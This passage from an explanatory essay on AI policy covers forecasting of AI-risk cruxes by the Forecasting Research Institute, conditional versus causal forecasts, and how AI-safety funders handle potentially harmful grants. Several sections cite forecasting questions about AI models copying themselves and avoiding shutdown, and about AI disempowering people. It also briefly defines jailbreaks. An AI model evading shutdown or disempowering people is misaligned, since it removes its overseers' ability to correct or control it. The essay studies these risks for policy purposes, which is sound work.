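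## Can forecasters find and settle the cruxes?

The arguments about weights, chips and racing all depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much racing adds to the risk of losing control of AI. Forecasters can at least estimate them carefully and check later who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Josh Rosenberg founded with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, has tried both to find the questions that divide people about AI and to predict the answers. It surveys subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

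### Looking for better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events in the next few decades that would reveal the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then described events that would change it, usually at three successive dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

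The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have seriously disempowered people in some country, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

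McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with a deadline of 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

The platform questions were a weak comparison, though, because people had chosen them out of interest and not for how informative they were about extinction. The most informative of them would resolve only 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 3.55% for the disempowerment question. The most informative question overall, about AI causing deaths on a large scale by 2050 without an effective response, would resolve 6.34%.

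### How the measure works

These percentages measure how far an answer would move someone's beliefs. In an example from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The two figures have to average out to what she believes now:

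0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

The measure compares these changes with what Alice would learn from a crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe happens. It uses logarithms, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

Alice's uncertainty starts at H(0.2) = 0.500. She can expect it to fall to 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.490 once she learns the answer. The question therefore resolves about 2% of her uncertainty, which is about as much as the best questions achieved for people worried about AI in FRI's next project.

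### Two groups that could not persuade each other

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in its network. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read, debated online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

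The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously during those two months. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The table shows how the answer would affect a typical pair of participants, using the researchers' names for them.

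| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Now | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (worried) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael puts the chance of a yes at 31.5%, and Blake puts it at 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22% and calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points after the answer, about 5% smaller than before. (A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7.) A yes would widen the gap between the pair. The expected gap shrinks only because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried.

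Someone whose estimate starts near zero can't expect it to change much. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their estimate should already be higher than 0.1%. The researchers also did not ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, and such a combination might change their estimates much more than any single answer.

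Worried participants and sceptics would both learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. In expectation, learning the answer to this question would widen the typical gap between the groups. Agreeing to investigate someone's crux is therefore not enough if the other side doesn't trust the people who will judge the result.

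Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) that AI would cause a wider set of terrible outcomes, including mass death and very low well-being, within the next thousand years. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI this decade still needs to know which date is closer to correct.

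*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found that economists' forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will improve. If that is right, better forecasts of AI progress alone would leave most of their dispute unresolved.

### When an answer arrives

Nearly all of these questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, so it is too early to tell whether the answers will reduce disagreement as predicted. Some related predictions have already reached their deadlines.

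Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about biology. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A randomly chosen group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

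| Share of novices completing all three main tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The small difference between the groups could easily be chance. The median forecast for the risk of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% before the results to 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their estimates also became more alike.

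The trial was about as conclusive on the question it tested as one study can be, but a disease outbreak also depends on many other things, including whether anyone wants to cause one. Even the forecasters who had best predicted the trial's result initially put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, close to everyone else's estimate. The result also applies to AI models that are now well over a year old.

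In a separate FRI study, the median expert said that the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The panel Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year nevertheless gave an initial median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. This was a different panel, so the result does not prove that anyone failed to change their mind as promised. But it is a reason to ask forecasters again after an answer arrives and check whether their forecasts change as much as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this for their own questions from 2030.

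### Moving a belief without changing a decision

FRI's "value of information" counts any change in belief, even if nobody would act differently because of it. Unlike the value calculated for Ana and Ben, it doesn't depend on gains, losses or the available options.

Suppose a government will impose a costly restriction on AI only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe without the restriction is above 30%. One official puts the risk at 2%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 6%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to about 1.6%. A second official puts the risk at 28%. A different event, with a 25% chance of happening, would raise that estimate to 31%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to 27%.

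| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 2% | 28% |
| Risk after a yes | 6% | 31% |
| Risk after a no | 1.6% | 27% |
| Uncertainty resolved | 3.2% | 0.12% |
| Could the answer change the decision? | No | Yes |

The first question scores about 26 times as high as the second on FRI's measure, but answering it has no value for the decision. Answering the second has some value, though perhaps not much, since 31% is barely above the threshold. An organisation that ranked questions by FRI's measure would fund the wrong study.

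The break-even point can also be very low. One of the sceptics wrote that the policy response should be the same whether AI has a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity. For that person, whether the risk is 1% or 25% is not a crux, although the two groups spent eight weeks debating it. It would have been better to start by asking all 22 participants which policies they supported, and at what level of risk they would stop supporting them.

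Even if forecasters agreed on the size of the risk, they could still disagree about whether a policy helps. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% might oppose a pause if they expect it to raise the risk to 25%. Settling that disagreement requires forecasts of how the policy would change the risk.

### Forecasts that assume a policy

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Rosenberg and colleagues collected several forecasts of this kind, each assuming a particular policy is adopted. The table shows the worried group's median forecasts.

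| By 2030 | Chance of this | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international agreements pause AI development for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| The US and China join a well-funded AI safety body | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% |

The sceptics' median barely moved in any of these cases. It was 0.09% with the pause and 0.10% without it. Mandatory testing did not change either group's median estimate, although it is one of the most widely discussed AI policies.

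In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the results. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when they also assumed two sets of safeguards.

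One set would require the most advanced AI models to have closed weights and protection against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The other would make companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. The forecasters estimated that the two sets together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is close to what a government deciding on open weights needs to know, but it doesn't separate the effect of closed weights from that of the other measures. If screening accounts for most of that reduction, a government could leave weights open and still get most of the benefit. The forecasters also estimated only the harm prevented, not what researchers and companies would lose.

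In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert on a panel put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Combining these estimates requires the probability of each scenario. FRI first described its panel's figures as those probabilities, but critics pointed out that the figures were predictions of how the panel would later vote. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* now includes the correction.

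The experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. Forecasting questions need exact rules like this to be scored fairly, but a policymaker who relied on the score alone would miss a major government restriction.

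Other attempts have been smaller. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a workshop where about 20 people considered American AI policies, but only five or six made forecasts on each question.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

The drop from 21.8% to 9% in the worried group's figures is how much their estimate of the risk would change if they learned that a six-month pause had happened, which may differ from how much the pause itself would reduce the risk. Rival governments would have to trust each other enough to agree on an enforced international pause, and that trust might reduce the risk even without the pause. So a government that paused alone should not expect the same benefit.

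The error can also make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out fairly safe or very dangerous, governments are much more likely to regulate it if it looks dangerous, and regulation halves the risk in either case.

| | AI is fairly safe | AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without regulation | 4% | 40% |
| Risk with regulation | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that governments regulate | 10% | 80% |

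Most of the worlds with regulation are dangerous ones, so the average risk in them is

(0.1 × 2% + 0.8 × 20%) / (0.1 + 0.8) = 18%.

Without regulation, it is

(0.9 × 4% + 0.2 × 40%) / (0.9 + 0.2) = about 11%.

A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore put the risk at 18% if governments regulate and 11% if they don't. A minister who took the difference as the effect of regulation would reject a policy that always halves the risk.

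Rosenberg and colleagues knew of this problem. They concluded from the participants' explanations that most were considering everything the event would reveal about the world. They therefore warn against using the forecasts to judge whether an event would itself be good or bad.

Forecasts about "warning shots" (accidents or attacks that reveal how dangerous AI is) can easily switch between associating them with higher risk and with lower risk. The worried group considered a pair of events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, the estimates were 17% and 23%. Such events would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but they could also frighten governments into acting, and people can reasonably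 disagree about which matters more.

The experts in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI disempowered people in one country by 2030 than if it didn't. A reader asked why such an event wouldn't make people safer by serving as a warning. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that disempowerment might provoke a weaker response than deaths would.

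Researchers can get closer to a causal estimate by holding constant whatever would make a government adopt the policy. The study of biological risk partly did this by telling experts what AI could do, then asking about the same situation with and without safeguards. Experts therefore couldn't infer from the safeguards that AI had become more dangerous, but they could still infer other things, such as how competent governments were.

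Forecasters could also imagine that something irrelevant decides whether the policy is adopted. Instead of asking about the risk "if Congress passes the law", a researcher could ask about two worlds that are identical until a senator misses a flight in one of them, and the law passes or fails by that one vote. The comparison between slow and rapid AI progress needs the same care. Progress might be slow because the technology proved difficult, so the fall from 10% to 2% does not show what governments would gain by deliberately slowing progress.

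### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

Critics doubt that this work influences decision-makers. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues that nearly $100 million in charitable funding for forecasting has produced little evidence of better decisions. The author can cite hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria as results of other grants, but knows of no comparable case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Forecasting is also fun, so people can easily mistake it for useful work.

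In a *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"*, Rosenberg replied that forecasts have informed AI companies' safety policies, advice to senior American security officials and research at government agencies. Most of the details are confidential. In the clearest public example, FRI's 2022 tournament helped inspire the funder Coefficient Giving to call for better tests of AI. Forecasters had predicted that AI would soon master most existing tests, and progress on them was not a crux for people who disagreed about AI's effects.

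Here, finding cruxes contributed to a real decision about what research to fund, but nobody has shown that the new tests led a government or company to choose better. FRI has shown its funders more of the confidential evidence, which outsiders can't check. One commenter objected that FRI had not shown whether its influence was helpful or harmful. Another thought superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the companies' safety policies worse.

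Rosenberg accepts some of the criticism. He wrote that forecasting's impact "has been far from the dream", that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, and that fitting conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need is still a challenge. He also says conditional forecasts about policies are often the most useful to decision-makers, but that prediction markets have no good way to produce causal ones. AI may soon make conditional forecasts over a hundred times cheaper. This would help with the main drawback of *Conditional Trees*, the labour of conducting interviews and writing questions, but it would not by itself make the forecasts causal.

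Some people defend forecasting that doesn't directly guide decisions. In a discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the forum LessWrong, one defender said the purpose of some forecasting is to establish what people expect and who predicts best. That could be valuable later if governments come to rely on the people with the best records. The argument is weaker as a defence of forecasts commissioned for a particular decision.

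An agency that commissions a forecast could write down, before seeing the result, what it plans to do and which results would change the plan. This would make it easier to check whether the forecast influenced the decision. The agency could publish the record once the decision was no longer sensitive.

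## How have funders acted when a grant might do harm?

A charity that wants to reduce the risks of AI can end up paying for work that increases them. In the best-known case, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory trying to build the technology that worried its donor.

### A seat on the board

The grant gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time and took the seat, has said that the aim was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He also accepts that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. The grant therefore made sense if the expected good from the influence was greater than the harm from any acceleration. If acceleration did 5 units of harm and a more careful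 OpenAI would do 50 units of good, a 10% chance that the seat would make OpenAI more careful was enough to offset the harm.

People still disagree about how much the grant accelerated OpenAI's research. One critic treats such research as a series of independent attempts, each costing $1 million and having perhaps a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. On those assumptions, an extra $30 million would raise the chance of success from zero to 26% for a laboratory with no other money, from 63% to 73% for one that already had $100 million, and from 95% to 96% for one that had $300 million. OpenAI's original backers had offered up to $1 billion, so the grant would have added little, provided that OpenAI could have drawn on those offers. A defender of the grant who has reviewed the correspondence from the time thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised its next round of funding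 sooner.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement instead. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation that works on AI risk. OpenAI's grant was eight times as large. An endorsement on this scale could have helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about AI, so showing that others would have replaced the money doesn't fully answer the charge that the grant accelerated AI development.

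A donor whose money is easy to replace can't do much harm by giving it, but can't gain much influence by threatening to withdraw it either. This also weakens the case for the grant, because Open Philanthropy's influence had to come from one board vote and from persuasion. The same defender says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but concedes that it is hard to show what any single board member changed. According to a second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy employee said that the board seat had led to improvements, but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them.

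OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, attracted $1 billion from Microsoft and became one of the leading AI developers. Much the same would probably have happened without Open Philanthropy's grant, so this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake. A safer OpenAI wouldn't have shown that it was a good decision either. It is fairer to judge the grant by whether Open Philanthropy had good reason in 2017 to expect one board seat to change important decisions. Public evidence gives only weak support to the claims that the money did serious harm or that the seat achieved much.

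### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has long practised worldview diversification. It divides its money among several sets of values and beliefs that it finds plausible, rather than giving everything to the cause that looks best. One set might put people alive today first, another farm animals, and another future generations. In a newsletter from late 2025, Coefficient Giving's Klemin listed the idea among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. The sums at stake have grown, and the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025.

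Separate budgets work well when people disagree about which of two good causes is better. Someone who would rather help chickens than prevent pandemics loses little if a colleague spends a different budget on preventing pandemics. But if one team thinks another team's grant is harmful, separate budgets let the grant go ahead, and the first team may spend its own money undoing the damage. Coefficient Giving appears to have said little in public about how it settles such disputes.

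### One enthusiast is enough

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes smaller grants, many of them for work on AI risk. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) reported that its managers had decided on a round of grants by combining independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus. By about 2022, they usually funded a project if at least one of them was excited about it, and a manager needed a strong reason to veto a grant that a colleague championed. They explained this in replies to a critical post, *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*.

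Outside experts could be harder to overrule than colleagues. For grants in biology and policy, one manager said, the fund asked one or two experts and would probably reject the project if their opinions were negative. Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, set a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers than for policy research, and could recall only three grants for such direct work in the previous year. Bergal worried that a project might promote a harmful policy, make an issue partisan, make people who care about the long-term future look incompetent, or take the place of a better project.

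One commenter replied that bad policies seldom become law because so many people have to agree to them. The commenter added that funders almost never assess the risk of doing nothing, for example that somebody worse might get a minister's attention if this applicant doesn't. Bergal agreed that the first two dangers were very unlikely for most grants. She said she had rejected projects mainly because she saw little upside and some risk in their proposals, so the fund seldom turned down anything it thought might be extremely valuable. It didn't have time to estimate the risks numerically for every application.

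The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out any grant with a high enough probability of doing great harm, according to *Our grantmaking process*. It worries most about work that speeds up AI, then about work that makes dangerous AI look safe.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly advises the investor Jaan Tallinn, gives objectors less power. It asks several "recommenders" to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct money. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns giving $1,000 to the applicant they think would do the most good with it, so an applicant that one recommender rates highly can get a large grant even if the others think it useless.

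Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund can object to a grant publicly. The fund marks the grant with one star if one recommender objects and two if more than one does. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio with two stars, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, also with two stars. Under a previous rule, a single recommender could keep a grant off the public list by objecting, but the grant would still be paid. Recommenders in one round unanimously gave up that right, because anyone who had it and didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every grant.

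SFF also creates an artificial recommender that averages everyone's estimates, but in 2025 it directed only about a tenth of the money. Averaging doesn't protect against harm unless people can enter negative numbers, which one former recommender has proposed allowing. Suppose three people value a grant at +6, −10 and −10. The average is −4.7, but it becomes +2 if the lowest permitted entry is zero.

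*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that about 86% of SFF's 2025 money went to AI. The AI Policy Institute was recommended for $1.6 million, none of it from the three recommenders whom SFF had chosen to focus on fairness. MIRI, which now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, also got $1.6 million, mostly as a promise to match other donations. Recommenders focused on freedom accounted for 97% of MIRI's amount, and the artificial average contributed nothing. No AI policy group on the published list has a star, so either nobody thought these grants harmful or nobody wanted to say so publicly.

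For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) budgeted $14–28 million for its main round and again appointed separate recommenders for freedom and fairness. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says the freedom group wants to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, while one of the fairness group's aims is to resist monopolies in advanced AI. A plan for a powerful AI regulator might appeal to the fairness group and alarm the freedom group. Under SFF's method, one enthusiastic recommender in either group could still fund it.

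### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several people can carry out a project alone. Even if they all want to do good and their estimates of the project's value are right on average, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and that person's estimate is usually too high.

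Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each funder's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. One funder has a 31% chance of wrongly seeing a positive value and a 69% chance of seeing a negative one. If five funders make independent estimates, the chance that at least one wants to pay is

1 − 0.69^5 = 84%.

The chance would be 52% with two funders and over 97% with ten. These figures assume that the funders' errors are independent. If all five funders relied on the same expert and made the same mistake, the chance would still be 31%.

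One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. They became a plague, and many others could have imported wild rabbits before him but hadn't.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would have people act alone less often, and suggest several ways to follow it. The simplest is to share evidence and discuss it, but this takes time, people may still disagree afterwards, and sharing the information is sometimes itself dangerous.

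Another remedy, which needs no communication, is for each funder to estimate a project's value as if all the others had rejected it, because a funder's decision matters only if nobody else would pay. Careful bidders at auctions similarly bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated most. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a version of this reasoning. If good and harmful projects are equally common, worth +1 and −1, a funder whose estimate is positive should think the project 69% likely to be good. After learning that the other four funders' estimates were negative, that funder should lower the probability to 8%.

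A third remedy is to defer to the group even when one still disagrees with it. The table compares these approaches for five funders.

| Who can approve a grant | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Average value if half are good | Average value if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, with no others | 69% | 31% | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Any of the five | 99.7% | 84% | 0.08 | 0.63 |
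| Any of the five, if their estimate is above 2.2 | 80% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Any two who agree | 97% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| A majority | 83% | 17% | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| The average of all five estimates | 87% | 13% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| All five (anyone can veto) | 16% | 0.3% | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Averaging works best when half the proposals are good, because it uses all the funders' information. The threshold of 2.2 is roughly the best for funders who can't talk to each other. It does much better than letting each funder follow their first impression, but not as well as voting.

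### What a veto blocks

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem from the curse, because it stops 84% of the good projects in the example as well as nearly every harmful one. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this and cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the other four think would do good.

LTFF's critic had the same worry, that if several experts with different views can each veto a policy grant, the real standard may be much higher than any one of them would set. One of the fund's managers replied that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, but thought on reflection that it might consult more for policy grants than for others.

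*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that independent action has done more good than harm. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The last column of the table shows that the strength of this objection depends on the share of proposals that are good. If 80% are good, letting any funder act is as good as a majority vote and about five times as good as giving everyone a veto. If only 20% are good, letting any funder act loses 0.47 per proposal, while majority votes and vetoes each gain about 0.03.

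Whether a funder should let one objection block a grant therefore depends on how often projects of that kind do harm and how much harm they do. The example assumes that harmful projects do as much harm as good projects do good, but publishing a method for making a dangerous virus could do far more harm than a typical good grant does good. A veto makes sense for such a project, but less so for a policy think tank, which is most likely to fail by being ignored.

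Letting any two funders approve a grant is a reasonable compromise for most AI policy work. A funder who favors an unpopular idea then needs only one other supporter, and almost all the good projects in the example still get money. SFF could try this on the grants that its recommenders have starred.

### Private reasons

Outsiders can't tell how often these organisations have stopped something harmful or blocked something good, because the organisations mostly keep their reasons for rejecting applicants private. Some applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were told that an anonymous person had vetoed them, but not why. Bergal confirmed that the fund sometimes acted on information about a person that it could not share. The LTFF's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes projects that the fund only just accepted or rejected, but it fictionalises them. SFF promises not to share its evaluations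 widely without the applicant's permission, though individual recommenders may publish their own if they respect applicants' privacy.

Oliver Habryka, then one of LTFF's managers, said that nearly all the fund's policy applicants asked it not to publish anything about their grants, since publicity usually harms such work.

This secrecy makes the unilateralist's curse worse. The funder in the example should become far more cautious after learning that four others saw negative values, but may never find out. At least one policy group that LTFF rejected later got money from another funder. Even hearing about a rejection doesn't tell a funder much, because most applicants are turned down for ordinary reasons such as a weak plan or the funder's limited budget. Funders could help each other by privately sharing whether they would have rejected a project even with unlimited money. A yes would suggest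 that they thought the project was useless or harmful, and the funders could then discuss why without telling the public.

### Paying both sides

A funder who can't tell whether a policy helps doesn't hedge by supporting both its advocates and its opponents if the two grants cancel out. Suppose one grant of 1 unit raises the chance that a government adopts the policy by ten percentage points, and another lowers it by ten. The funder has spent 2 units and the chance is unchanged, so the outcome is no better whichever side is right.

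Ana and Ben would waste money in the same way if Ben paid to lobby for the policy and Ana paid to lobby against it. They would do better to cancel both payments and jointly buy the study that is right 80% of the time, which was worth 3.2 to her and 3.4 to him. If the study cost 2, each would pay only 1. This works only if the government will act on the result. If it won't, or if Ana and Ben disagree about values instead of facts, they should still cancel the lobbying and spend the money on something else.

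Supporting two sides can be a hedge if success on one side doesn't undo success on the other. Open Philanthropy has funded work to speed up science and work to prevent pandemics. Faster science might help terrorists design viruses, but better defences would make that less dangerous. A funder can also reasonably pay people on each side to write their best arguments for the same readers. This produces information, which lobbying campaigns seldom do because few campaigners report that they were wrong.

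Some funders pay for research on the underlying question. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for strategic analysis as well as policy work. An applicant could therefore ask for money to find out whether a policy helps before anyone promotes it.

Open Philanthropy's staff have also examined whether its grants might do harm. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asked whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science, for instance by helping government agencies test better ways of funding it. Clancy estimated that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and weighed this benefit against the danger that science will let small groups engineer deadly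 viruses sooner.

If civilisation itself were not at risk, speeding up science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers raised the annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. The forecasts that Clancy used, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, were well below that. The risk of extinction was harder to dismiss, and the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. With the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. If nothing else in the model changed, the superforecasters' figure would raise that threshold to about 14,000 years.

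Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters, and therefore towards faster science. The study didn't settle the dispute, but it showed that common objections, such as more frequent pandemics that kill many people without ending civilisation, would not change the answer under the available forecasts. It remained unclear which forecasters to believe and how much the distant future is worth. Open Philanthropy could fund more research on the first question, but the second is partly a matter of values, which it would have to decide for itself.

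## What if further considerations keep reversing the sign?

Clancy's study of faster science ended with two open questions. For some policies nobody can write such a short list, because each answer raises another question whose answer may reverse the advice again.

### When a policy needs two claims to be true

Suppose the policy in the running example gains 10 only if two independent claims are both true, and otherwise loses 20. Ana and Ben agree that each claim is 80% likely. The chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the policy is worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 20 = −0.8, and they should turn it down. A committee that debated the claims in separate meetings would favour the policy after each one, because 80% is well above the break-even probability of 2/3.

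The more claims a policy depends on, the more confident its supporters must be in each one. If the claims are equally likely, each must be at least 82% likely when there are two and at least 92% likely when there are five.

Resolving one crux may therefore not settle whether the policy helps or harms. If Ana and Ben learn that the first claim is true, the policy's expected value rises to +4, but the policy still has a 20% chance of doing harm. If success also depended on a third claim that was 80% likely to be true, learning that the first was true would raise the chance of success only from 51% to 64%, which is still too low to act on.

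These figures assume that the claims are unrelated. The chance that both are true could be as high as 80% if they tend to be true together, or as low as 60% if they tend to exclude each other. The policy's value could therefore be anywhere from −2 to +4, so Ana and Ben could agree about each claim and still disagree about the policy.

Two reversals can also cancel out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that chip controls slow China down and, independently, an 80% chance that slowing China down makes the world safer. The controls help if both claims are true. They also help if both are false, because they would then speed China up, and that would make the world safer. The chance that they help is therefore 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, and their expected value is +0.4, rather than the −0.8 that results from counting only the first case. An analyst has to work out which combinations of answers make a policy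 help before multiplying the probabilities.

### A ladder of reversals

In the 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. For example, if a hiker carefully fine-tunes a route by compass and then notices that the needle has come loose, the earlier calculations are useless, however precise they were.

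One of Bostrom's examples is whether to fund nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines at the scale of molecules.

| Next argument | Advice |
|---|---|
| It could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
| It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it |
| Someone will develop it anyway, and it had better be responsible people. | Fund it |
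| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare. | Don't fund it |
| Nobody will prepare until a huge project begins, and a project that begins early takes longer, which leaves more time. | Fund it |
| Superintelligence or mass surveillance could reduce the danger if it came first. | Oppose funding |
| Opposition would alienate scientists whose help matters more elsewhere. | Don't oppose funding |

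Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder and sees no reason to think the seventh step is the last. The third and fourth steps also appear, almost unchanged, in the dispute about racing to build AI.

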